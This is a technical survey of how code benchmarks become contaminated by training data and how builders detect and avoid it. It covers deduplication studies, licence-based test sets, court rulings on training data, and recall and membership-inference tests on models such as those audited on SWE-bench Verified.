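| Value of the next code element | PHOG | 71.2% | 77.8% |
| Identifiers only | PHOG | 48.9% | 61.4% |
| Text strings only | PHOG | 25.6% | 43.9% |
| Variable names | JsNice | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Method names in Java (F1 score) | code2vec | 44.7% | 51.0% |

We can use the formula to estimate how well the neural network did on the copied files. For a random split like this one, Allamanis expected about 24% of the test files to have a copy in the training set. If those files also contained about 24% of the test tokens, the network must have predicted roughly 74% of their tokens correctly, compared with 49% in the other files. For identifiers, the figures are about 46% and 9%.

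Removing duplicates from the training set as well left accuracy on clean test files almost unchanged, at 49.2%. So the extra copies in training had raised the measured score without making the network better at predicting new code.

The overlap between training and test sets also depends on how a researcher splits the data. In Java-Large, a dataset of 1.9 million files, a random split by file would leave 24.1% of test files with a copy in the training set. The dataset's actual split assigns whole projects to one set or the other, which lowers the figure to 8.9%. Many copies are in the same project as the original, such as several versions of one file, and splitting by project keeps them together. The remaining 8.9% of test files have copies in other projects, as when two projects vendor the same library.

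### Why larger models gain more

Allamanis also varied the network's size by changing the length of the vectors that represent each token. The gap between the scores with and without duplicates widened as the network grew, probably because a larger network has more capacity left to memorise particular files after learning general patterns.

Duplicated code can put models in the wrong order. Suppose 24% of the test files have copies in training. A small model scores 50% on new files and 60% on copied ones, while a large model scores 49% and 80%. Overall, the small model scores 52.4% and the large one 56.4%. The large model appears clearly better, although it is slightly worse at predicting new code.

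Allamanis recommends also testing a method that can only memorise, such as one that finds the most similar training file and copies its answer. If this method does nearly as well as the models being evaluated, the test set probably contains many duplicates. The check requires access to the training data, so it works only for open-corpus models.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to today's language models. Today's models are much larger, which should make memorisation easier, but they train on far more text, so any one file is a much smaller part of their training data. That data also isn't a random half of the collection the test set comes from, so the share of test files with copies in the training data may be very different from 24%.

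### How much of each benchmark has leaked

*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow et al., 2025) measured how much of 83 code benchmarks appears in the training data of StarCoder, a model chosen because that data is public. The study compared every benchmark item with every training file in the same language, about 1.7 trillion pairs. A MinHash search flagged about 6,700 pairs as possible copies, and two programmers reviewed each one. Fewer than a third were real copies. In one Java benchmark for code review, all 1,330 flagged pairs were false alarms, so leakage rates based only on an automatic search can be far too high.

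| Benchmark | Items | Leaked | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 40 | 40 (100%) | A copy of the benchmark on GitHub |
| BigCloneBench | 912 | 508 (55.7%) | One repository |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 53 (10.6%) | GitHub issues |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3 (1.8%) | |
| APPS | 10,000 | 108 (1.1%) | Repositories of LeetCode solutions |
| MBPP | 974 | 4 (0.4%) | |
| LiveCodeBench (code generation) | 511 | 0 | |

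On average, 4.8% of the items in a Python benchmark had leaked, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C or C++. A few benchmarks account for most of this leakage. Without QuixBugs, the Python average is about 2%. The reported rate for APPS is 10.8%, but 108 leaked items out of 10,000 is 1.1%. LiveCodeBench had no leaked items, as expected, since its problems are newer than StarCoder's training code.

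A low leakage rate limits how much the overall score can be inflated, because a model can't solve more than 100% of the leaked tasks. A model that solves 60% of the clean tasks in SWE-bench Verified and all of the leaked ones, which make up 10.6% of the benchmark, scores 64.2% overall. For MBPP, leakage can inflate the score by less than half a percentage point. Prediction loss has a similar limit, since it can't fall below zero. If copies make up 5% of a raw-file set and would otherwise be as hard to predict as the rest, they can lower the loss by at most 5%. A drop of that size could still change the order of two closely matched models.

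These limits depend on the leakage rates, which are probably too low. The search compared benchmark items with whole training files, so it would usually miss pasted fragments. It also missed independently written solutions. It found copies of only four MBPP problems in StarCoder's training data, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether StarCoder did better on the leaked problems. On the APPS test set, the 7-billion-parameter version solved 4.4% of the leaked problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. They conclude that leakage can inflate a score nearly fivefold, but the evidence is weak. There were at most 108 leaked problems, so 4.4% is fewer than five solved. They also didn't compare problems of equal difficulty. People tend to upload solutions to popular and relatively easy problems, and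 a model would do better on those even if it had never seen them.

### When contamination does not raise scores

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, controlled for difficulty better by comparing leaked samples with altered versions of the same samples. They also distinguished cases by which part of a task had leaked. For example, if the task is to write a function from a description, the training data may contain only the description (the input), only the function (the output), both separately, or both as a pair.

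For StarCoder and the 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, they selected 100 samples from the training data for each task and type of leak. Where only one half of a sample was meant to have leaked, they wrote the other half themselves. As a control, they renamed identifiers in each sample, for example from "fieldName" to "fieldIdentifier", without changing the logic. They then measured how closely the models' answers resembled the reference answers.

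Yang and colleagues found that scores rose consistently only when the input and output had leaked as a pair. The models then scored 5.6% to 21.8% higher, in relative terms, than on the renamed samples when writing code, and 6.5% to 18.4% higher when summarising it. For example, StarCoder's score for summarising Java rose from 40.4 to 47.9 on a measure of overlap with the reference summary. They found no significant increase when the model had seen only the input, only the output, or both separately.

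Renaming can change a score by itself, which weakens the control. When LLaMA translated Python functions into Java, and both halves had leaked separately, it scored 24.8 on the original samples and 26.5 on the renamed ones. The difference is much larger than the variation between runs, but the paper doesn't count it as significant, apparently because its test could detect only higher scores on the original samples. An increase of 5.6% is therefore hard to distinguish from a side effect of renaming. The larger increases are more convincing, especially because they appear in both models and both tasks.

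In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues used two much smaller models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which let them control the training data fully. They trained each model from scratch, with and without the test data, and then fine-tuned it by training it further on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, even paired leaks made no significant difference. But the leak had a large effect when they tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning, raising its score for translating Java into C# from 21.0 to 34.8. Fine-tuning on just 500 examples gradually removed this advantage as the number of passes over them increased.

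Later training may not make contamination harmless in current models. GPT-2's fine-tuning consisted of up to 50 passes over examples of a single task, which could easily overwrite what a model of 150 million parameters had memorised. Developers now train much larger models on a wide mix of tasks. DeepSeek's LiveCodeBench score drops sharply on problems published after the model's release date, which suggests that contamination can still matter a great deal after such training.

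A raw-file test is closest to the paired case. The model predicts each token from the text before it, and if the file was in the training data, the model was trained to predict the same tokens from the same text. We should therefore expect copies to lower the loss, as they did in Allamanis's experiments.

Leaks are harder to classify for repository tasks. A training record that combines an issue with its fix, like the pull-request records in StarCoder2's data, is a paired leak. An ordinary snapshot of the repository contains the fixed code without the issue, so it looks like a leak of the output alone. The model may well recall the fix anyway, because the task gives it the surrounding code, which the snapshot also contains with the fix in place. A builder should therefore treat both kinds of record as leaks, even though Yang and colleagues' results might suggest that leaking the output alone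 is harmless.

### When copies belong in the test

Copies don't always make a test unfair. Allamanis advises researchers to consider what code users will give the model when deciding whether to remove them. A tool that completes code as a programmer types should be tested without duplicates, because programmers paste copied code instead of typing it. But a test without duplicates would underestimate the usefulness of JsNice, which restores readable names in JavaScript that has been compressed or disguised. Its developers told Allamanis that users often submit bundles containing various versions of common libraries, and recognising those libraries is part of the tool's purpose.

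The same could be true of a model that explains unfamiliar repositories or looks for security flaws in them, since many repositories contain vendored libraries. A model is less likely to benefit when it works on a company's private code. That code may contain just as many copies, but if the originals are private too, the model has never seen them.

When copied files do belong in the test set, it's best to report scores on new and copied files separately. Readers can then weight the two scores to match their own code, which they couldn't do with a single average. In the earlier example, the scores were 50% on new files and 80% on copied ones, so someone whose code is 10% copied should expect 53%, and someone whose code is 60% copied should expect 68%.

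If the same library file appears a hundred times, the builder can also keep one copy and give it a weight of 100. This produces the same average as keeping every copy, with much less computing, and makes clear that the score depends heavily on a single file. If each distinct file should count equally, as in most tests of how well a model handles new code, the weight is 1.

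## Choosing code by licence

A builder can start with code that model developers tend to avoid, usually code under copyleft licences, instead of collecting test files and then searching for copies. If developers leave this code out of their training data for legal reasons, the builder can test on it whatever its age.

A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache, lets people use the code in almost any product as long as they keep the copyright notice. A weak copyleft licence, such as the LGPL, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish their changes to the original code. A strong copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires them to publish the source of the whole program that contains the code. The AGPL extends this duty to programs that people use over a network.

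Developers fear that a model trained on GPL code might reproduce it in a customer's product, and that the customer would then have to publish the product's source. It isn't clear that a court would require this, but the risk gives developers a reason to train only on permissive code. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repository tasks, uses copyleft projects because such code is less likely to be in training data. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have also built test sets this way, and have collected much of the evidence against relying on the licence alone.

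### The Heap

For *The Heap*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2025) collected copyleft code in 57 programming languages. They used GitHub's search to find repositories created between January 2008 and August 2024 and took up to 50,000 per language, starting with the most starred. They accepted 17 licences, 11 of them weak copyleft.

The 733,663 repositories contained 96,990,250 files, not counting those with fewer than 10 words or more than 10 megabytes. Removing exact duplicates left 32,666,778. The reduction was most extreme in R, where 44,993 repositories contained only 11,679 distinct files, so at least 33,000 of those repositories added no new files.

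The team then looked for copies of these files in five public corpora: versions 1 and 2 of The Stack, RedPajama, GitHub Code and CodeParrot. After removing comments and whitespace, they found exact copies by hash and near-duplicates with MinHash, using seven-character shingles and a similarity threshold of 0.7. The published files are the unmodified originals.

Katzy and colleagues kept the files that had copies and flagged them. Each file has two true-or-false values per corpus, one for exact copies and one for near-duplicates. This is more useful than deleting the files, because whether a file is contaminated depends on the model. Someone testing StarCoder2 can drop the files flagged for version 2 of The Stack and keep those that appear only in RedPajama. But many of the 32.7 million files may be unsuitable for a given model, and the paper doesn't say how many have flags.

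The team left out two other corpora, the Pile and CodeClippy, because removing comments requires knowing each file's language, and neither corpus records it reliably. This weakens their guarantee against contamination for models trained on those corpora, since a file with no flags could still be in the Pile, although the team describes the exclusion as protecting that guarantee.

### How a GPL file gets into The Stack

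The sample record in the paper is kernel.lisp, a 125-line Common Lisp file from whily/yalo, a repository with 571 stars and a GPL-2.0 licence. Both flags for version 1 of The Stack are false, but both for version 2 are true, even though BigCode intended version 2 to contain only files with a permissive licence or none. Anyone who chose this file to test StarCoder2 because of its licence might have been testing whether the model had memorised it.

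The record doesn't show how the file got there. Somebody may have copied it into another repository, the project may have added its licence later, or BigCode's software may have failed to recognise the licence. Popescu (2025), in *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, considers the last explanation likely for much of the copyleft code in version 2. GH Archive had no licence information for 96.93% of the repositories, so BigCode relied on a detection tool, which can treat code as unlicensed when its licence is in an unusual format.

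Hugging Face used a similar method for version 3. Its software scans files with names such as LICENSE, COPYING or README for licences, then applies each licence it finds to every file in the same folder and its subfolders. If several licences cover a file, the software combines them. It excludes files covered by a non-permissive licence and keeps the rest, including files with no detected licence.

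Suppose a student copies one GPL file, with the GPL notice at the top, into a new repository. The software labels the copied file permissive if the project has an MIT licence in its main folder, and unlicensed if the project has no licence. The file stays in the corpus in both cases, because the software doesn't check ordinary source files for licences. If the student had copied an entire GPL library with its own COPYING file, the software would have excluded that folder.

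GPL projects often include copies of permissively licensed libraries, so a builder who takes every file from a GPL project will collect some code that most models have seen, even if the licence filter works perfectly.

Test-set builders and model developers may also disagree about which licences to exclude. According to BigCode's *Datasets*, the first release of The Stack included code under three weak copyleft licences, the MPL, EPL and LGPL. BigCode removed this code in version 1.1, but The Heap includes code under all three licences. Developers who trained a model on version 1.0 may therefore have included some of The Heap's files in its training data.

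### How much copyleft code is in open corpora

In an earlier study, *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024) measured how much copyleft code had entered six public corpora. They downloaded 35 million files from GPL and AGPL repositories in 32 languages, with up to 10,000 repositories per language. They hashed these files and all 514 million files in the corpora, and found 38 million exact copies. They also searched the opening comments of the corpus files for GPL and AGPL notices.

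| Corpus | Permissive code only? | Files (millions) | Exact copies of files in GPL or AGPL projects | Files with a GPL or AGPL notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | Yes | 262.7 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| RedPajama | Yes | 28.8 | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| The Pile | No | 18.0 | 22.8% | 4.6% |
| CodeParrot | No | 18.7 | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| GitHub Code | No | 115.1 | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| CodeClippy | No | 71.1 | 11.2% | 4.0% |

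The two corpora with a licence filter had far fewer files with copyleft notices. The filter's effect on exact copies is less clear, since GitHub Code had the lowest share of them despite having no filter. The corpora also differ in their languages and in how their creators removed duplicates, so this is only a rough comparison.

In version 1 of The Stack, 16.1 million files were exact copies, but only 2.1 million files had a copyleft notice, so at least 14 million of the copies had none. Some of these are probably GPL files whose authors never added a notice, and others are permissive libraries that GPL projects had vendored. Katzy and colleagues point out that a match doesn't show that anyone broke a licence. A test builder still has to remove the matching file.

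The figures are also a lower bound, because the search found only exact copies. They give the share of each corpus that matches copyleft code, but a test builder needs the share of copyleft code that is in the corpus.

Popescu's thesis makes it possible to calculate this for Java. To build a test set called StackLessV2, Popescu downloaded about 10,000 GPL and AGPL projects, again starting with the most-starred, and compared their files with the Java files in version 2 of The Stack.

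| Step | Files (millions) |
|---|---|
| Downloaded | 7.80 |
| Automatically generated | −0.04 |
| Duplicates within the download | −4.73 |
| Exact copies in The Stack v2 | −0.90 |
| Near-duplicates in The Stack v2 | −0.80 |
| Left | 1.33 |

After the first two removals, about 3.03 million distinct files remained. Of these, 30% had an exact copy in The Stack and another 26% had a near-duplicate. Some of the near-duplicates may only share boilerplate, and less popular projects probably have fewer copies. But even counting only exact copies, a builder who relied on the licence would have had a test set with three out of ten files in The Stack.

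The licence is still a useful first filter, because The Stack contains most permissively licensed code of the same age. If the model's training corpus is open, the builder can then remove the remaining copies of training code. Popescu describes a study that used StackLessV2, with near-duplicates removed, to examine how StarCoder2 processes code that wasn't in its training data.

### Does the argument work for closed-corpus models?

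If a model's corpus is closed, the builder can't check whether its developer excluded copyleft code. Developers may have become more careful. Katzy and colleagues found a sharp rise in the share of models trained only on permissive code around the time BigCode released The Stack. They attribute the rise partly to lawsuits over other kinds of training data. But of the 53 models they found that had trained on whole code files, only 23 had developers who claimed to use permissive code alone. The other 30 included OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3.5. The survey covers models up to 2023, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

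There is also direct evidence that OpenAI used copyleft code. Katzy and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave three of OpenAI's early code models the first lines of functions from the Linux kernel, which is under the GPL. On average, the models' completions matched about 50% of the original code. Some of the matching code could be what any C programmer would write, but it would be surprising if the models' training data included none of the kernel.

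The legal argument for excluding copyleft code is also weaker than it looks. Permissive licences require attribution, which coding models rarely provide. A company that trains on MIT code without crediting its authors must believe it doesn't need to follow the licence, for example because training is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. By the same reasoning, it could train on GPL code. The company might still avoid the GPL because publishing a product's source is a much heavier obligation than adding a few names, but this is a business decision that could change with each model.

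### Court rulings on training data

The main lawsuit about code is *Doe v. GitHub*, which anonymous programmers brought in 2022 against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. They alleged that the companies had trained the coding assistant Copilot on "all available public GitHub repositories", which would include copyleft ones, and that it sometimes reproduced their code without the author's name or licence. There is little doubt that the companies used GitHub code. Mullin (2026) states it as fact in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, which defends the ruling in their favour. But the case hasn't established which repositories they used.

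In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of one of the programmers' claims, which relied on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. This section prohibits removing copyright information from a work. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), the court reasoned that Copilot creates new works that never contained this information, so nobody has removed it. The programmers also argued that the companies had removed the information from the training data, but they had not properly raised this argument earlier, so the court declined to consider it.

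The ruling doesn't decide whether training on open-source code infringes copyright. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, quotes the court as saying that the "complaint is not about training." The article also quotes Duane O'Brien, the head of the Open Source Initiative, who notes that the question of whether the companies honoured the licences is still before the lower court. This part of the case is two claims for breach of contract.

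Courts have ruled both for and against companies that trained on other kinds of text. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, a federal judge in California held that Meta's training on the work of 13 authors without their consent was fair use, and the authors asked for permission to appeal. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for the publisher Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had trained a legal search tool on summaries from the publisher's Westlaw database. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision for weakening fair use.

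It isn't clear how far the Ross decision applies to language models. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Ross has since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

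If courts treat training as fair use, developers will have less reason to exclude copyleft code, and the licence will become a worse guide to what future models have trained on. It will become a better guide if courts enforce the licences. Neither outcome would show what existing models trained on, so the builder should assume that a closed-corpus model may have seen any public copyleft file from before its release. The licence gives some additional protection for newer files, but the builder still has to check their dates.

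### Permission to publish the test files

A builder who publishes test files is redistributing other people's code. Permissive and copyleft licences both allow this on conditions that generally include keeping the copyright notices and supplying the licence text. Publishing GPL files in a larger collection doesn't place the other files under the GPL. If code has no licence, its author keeps all the usual rights, and the builder has no clear permission to republish it.

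Katzy and colleagues released The Heap for research only, partly to discourage developers from training on it. This condition is hard to reconcile with the GPL, which doesn't let people add restrictions when they pass on code it covers. A builder shouldn't count on such terms to keep test files out of training data.

The duty to keep notices can conflict with accurate scoring. A standard GPL notice is about 600 bytes long, and most models have memorised it. If a 4,000-byte file includes this notice and a model averages 0.50 bits per byte on the rest, the average for the whole file falls to about 0.43, which makes the model seem about 15% better at predicting the code than it is. The builder can avoid this by publishing the complete file but excluding the notice from the loss calculation. Deleting the notice would violate most licences. It would also be closer to what section 1202 prohibits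 than anything Copilot did, according to the appeals court's account, although the law applies only if the person has reason to know that the removal would help someone infringe.

Source files can also contain personal data, such as email addresses, passwords and access keys. For the training subset of The Stack v3, Hugging Face replaced these and people's names with placeholders. Katzy and colleagues also removed personal information before publishing 171 million opening comments from their 2024 study. This works less well for a test set, because placeholders change the text the model has to predict, and the file no longer matches its original hash. Removing an author's name from a copyright notice also removes the attribution the licence requires. It's usually simpler to leave out files that contain keys or private details and keep the names authors put in their own notices.

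### Opt-outs and takedowns

Some authors don't want their code in an AI dataset, even if the licence permits redistribution. The Heap and The Stack both let repository owners opt out. For The Stack, owners submit a list of repositories, and BigCode removes them from the next version after checking who owns them. BigCode also requires users to switch to the newest permitted version so that the removals take effect.

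When a project has many contributors, it is difficult to decide who can opt it out of a dataset. NixOS, an open-source operating system, has repositories in version 3 of The Stack. In the NixOS forum discussion *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, one contributor wanted them removed but had no authority to ask on the project's behalf. Another was happy for models to train on their contributions, because this would make the models better at Nix, the project's programming language. A third doubted that removal would achieve much, since models had probably trained on the code already.

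Removing a repository from a corpus doesn't remove it from models trained on an earlier version. For example, version 1.2 of BigCode's corpus left out repositories whose owners had opted out by 9 February 2023, but a model trained on version 1.1 may have learned from them. A test builder who searches only version 1.2 won't find those files and may wrongly treat them as unseen.

A takedown unrelated to code can still make a corpus's code harder to search. The Pile disappeared from its original site after a Danish rights group complained about a collection of books in it. Someone later uploaded a version without the books, but it no longer recorded the programming language of each code file, so The Heap couldn't check its files against the Pile.

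Test sets change for the same reasons, and a large project that opts out can remove many files at once. Suppose a model scored 0.50 bits per byte on 2,000 files of equal size, and the builder later has to remove 100 files on which it averaged 0.30. Its score on the remaining files is 0.51, although the model hasn't changed. The builder should number each version of the set and keep every model's score on every file. The builder can then recalculate old results on the remaining files without running the models again.

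### Publishing files or only their identifiers

A builder can avoid much of this by publishing only a list of repositories, commits, file paths and content hashes. Users then download the files themselves and check them against the hashes.

| | Publishing the files | Publishing identifiers and hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Needs a licence that allows redistribution | The builder redistributes no code |
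| Attribution and personal data | The builder's responsibility | Mostly left to the original host |
| If the owner deletes the project | The set stays complete unless the builder removes the files | Users may lose access to the files |
| Ease of use | One download | Thousands of downloads, possibly from several hosts |

The main drawback of identifiers is that projects disappear. If 17% of them did, as in the database that Maj and colleagues checked, users with a list of 2,000 files from different projects could download only 1,660. Users who downloaded the files in different years would also score models on slightly different sets. Software Heritage keeps copies of many deleted projects, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

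BigCode published version 2 of The Stack as identifiers, so users had to fetch the contents separately. Hugging Face included the contents in version 3 so that people could start training as soon as the download finished. A test set is much smaller than a training corpus, so fetching its files separately is easier. A reasonable compromise is to publish identifiers for everything and include the contents only where the licence clearly allows it. The builder can also keep a private copy of the whole set to rescore models after files disappear.

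Identifiers are less practical for repository tasks, because the tests need an entire codebase and often specific versions of other packages. Builders often distribute a container that holds the project and everything needed to run it. This means redistributing all the code inside, so the builder also has to check the licences of the dependencies.

### How copyleft code differs

A model's score on copyleft code may not reflect its ability on other code, because programmers in different fields prefer different licences. WordPress is under the GPL, for example, so a copyleft sample of PHP will contain many WordPress plugins. A copyleft sample of C is likely to contain a lot of operating-system code. Many popular web frameworks and machine-learning libraries have permissive licences, so a copyleft sample will contain less code of that kind.

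The mix of languages also depends on the builder's choices. In The Heap, Java, C++, PHP, C# and C make up 59% of the distinct files and Python only 5%. Eight languages reached the limit of 50,000 repositories, while SQL had only 130. TypeScript and shell scripts are missing, although the 2024 study found at least 10,000 strong copyleft repositories for each. A random sample of files from The Heap will have roughly this mix. Builders can correct it by drawing a fixed number of files per language or weighting the scores, but this won't make the projects within each language more typical.

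Removing copies makes the sample even more unusual, because it tends to remove conventional code. In StackLessV2, it removed more than half of the distinct Java files.

The builder can estimate how much a model gains from training on permissive files by comparing its scores on copyleft and permissive files in the same language, both for older code and for code written after the model's release. Suppose a model averages 0.52 bits per byte on copyleft files written after its release and 0.48 on permissive ones. It has trained on neither group, so the gap of 0.04 must come from differences in the code or from chance. If the same model averages 0.50 on older copyleft files and 0.40 on older permissive ones, the gap is 0.10. The extra 0.06 may come from training on the permissive files. That figure would be an underestimate if the model had also trained on some of the copyleft files, and it is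 valid only if the two kinds of code have always differed by the same amount.

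## Testing a model for signs that it has seen a file

When the training corpus is closed, the builder can't search it and has to test the model itself, because dates and licences give only indirect evidence of the contents. In a recall test, the builder prompts the model to complete or quote test material. This works on any model that answers prompts. Membership inference uses the probabilities that the model assigns to a file's tokens, but companies often don't reveal those probabilities. Both methods can produce strong evidence that a model has seen something. It is harder to establish exactly what it saw, because a capable model can produce a lot of ordinary code without having seen that particular file.

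### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) contains the most detailed public example of a recall test. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

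For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. To guide its questions, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change the target model's instructions, rephrase the question or supply the first words of the answer. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information the answer contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". In the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much to the target model. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the published examples by hand.

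In one example, the task was to fix a bug in the web framework Django, which accepted usernames that ended with a line break. The bug came from a search pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The human fix, called the gold patch, replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the task's ID and asked for the description and the gold patch. Gemini paraphrased the description, but its patch had the right file, both changed lines and the correct line numbers. Gemini could not have worked out the line numbers from the ID, so it had almost certainly seen the patch.

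The other two published examples are weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and it produced the two lines that the gold patch adds. But it put them before the code that looks for a username supplied under another name, so its version would reject some valid logins. Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the project before the fix. The prompt had also revealed that the fix stopped the behaviour they caused. The quotation shows that Claude had seen Astropy's code, but not that it had seen the fix.

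OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen some of the problems and solutions. This conclusion is convincing for Gemini and plausible for the others, but OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model recalled. It also didn't report a control test on tasks newer than the models, which would have shown how often the procedure gives false positives. The nearest substitute is its test of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to resist contamination. The procedure found fewer and weaker signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

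### Why OpenAI retired the benchmark

OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and others checked for behaviour that the issue didn't mention. In one task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name doesn't appear in the issue.

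These flaws make contamination more harmful, because a model that has seen the fix can meet requirements that other models have to guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark.

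At least 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, so a model without prior knowledge of them might not score above about 84%. The best models were already close to that. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better benchmarks are available.

### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

Many tasks are easier to compare when the model is asked for something smaller than a whole patch. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The models couldn't see the code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch.

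A model that knows a project well could often guess the file, so the researchers repeated the test on several comparison sets:

| Tasks | Number | o3 | Average of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 64% |
| Mostly newer issues from the SWE-bench projects | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 245 | 55% | 50% |
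| RefactorBench (reorganising Python code) | 39 | 43% | 34% |
| Issues from C# projects | 75 | 30% | 25% |

(These figures come from the paper's chart, which doesn't quite match the ranges in its text.)

The last two rows aren't good comparisons. RefactorBench's instructions average 15 tokens, compared with 451 for the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the C# tasks are in another language. The seven other projects are more informative because they include libraries such as NumPy and pandas, which any code model has probably seen.

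Liang and colleagues see two kinds of memorisation in these results, one of particular tasks and one of the SWE-bench projects in general. The evidence for the second is weak, because the models did no better on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects than on newer issues from the other popular projects. General memorisation of the SWE-bench projects should have helped with their newer issues too.

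The drop from SWE-bench tasks to newer issues fits memorisation of particular tasks better, but the newer issues may also be harder, for example if projects fix their obvious bugs first. The small gap between SWE-bench Verified and other SWE-bench tasks has a simpler explanation, which is that the engineers who selected the Verified tasks removed unclear ones. File paths and import statements in the issues don't account for the main difference. When the researchers excluded issues that mentioned them, o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, 50% on the newer issues and 47% on the other projects.

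In a second test, the researchers deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked eight of the models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also appeared in the fixed code. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 35% on SWE-bench Verified, 18% on newer issues from the same projects and 14% on the seven other projects. The drop is steeper than in the file-naming test, and exact wording is harder to guess than a file's location, so this test gives better evidence of memorisation.

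Each answer was also compared with the code from before the fix. This is useful because a model that has seen only an old copy of the project should tend to reproduce the bug. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the fixed code, but on the newer issues most models' answers were closer to the buggy code.

Finally, the researchers gave the models only the code just before each change and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. These rates are hard to interpret because many fixes change only a line or two, which a model could sometimes guess, and the researchers didn't run this test on the comparison sets.

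### Disguising a familiar project

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested recall by giving each model a task's ID and a few facts from the issue, then revealing more facts round by round. Human experts looked for correct details that the prompt hadn't supplied. For every model, they found what they considered clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. But they counted correctly naming a file or function as evidence, and a model could do that from general knowledge of the project. In more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled parts of the patch or the tests, which is harder to explain that way.

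The researchers then disguised the projects and measured whether the models solved fewer tasks. They reworded the issues, renamed the projects' files, classes and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote some of the code around the bug without changing the code's behavior. In one Django task, they renamed `django/db/models/fields/` to `storage_engine/object_models/entries/`. The agent produced the same patch but needed 217 actions instead of 37.

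| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the most evidence of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issues lowered them by at most 2 points. This suggests that the models relied more on familiarity with the projects than on recognising the issues. But good names also help someone who has never seen a project, so renaming might make any task harder.

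Chen and colleagues tested whether disguising a project makes its tasks harder to solve, using 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the disguise, and the researchers conclude that the disguise doesn't add difficulty. However, the same model solved about a quarter fewer tasks on SWE-bench Verified when they were disguised. A drop of that size here would be fewer than five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The researchers also tested only one model on the newer tasks, so the result is encouraging but not strong.

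### Membership inference

For raw files, a builder with access to token probabilities can use membership inference, which means querying a model to decide whether a given record was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set out this problem for classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. The idea also applies to language models, which usually predict a text better after training on it.

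*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods that each give a file a score. The lower the score, the more likely the model saw the file. The simplest score is the average loss per token, $\bar{L}_M(x) = L/N$, where $L$ is model $M$'s total loss in bits on a file $x$ of $N$ tokens.

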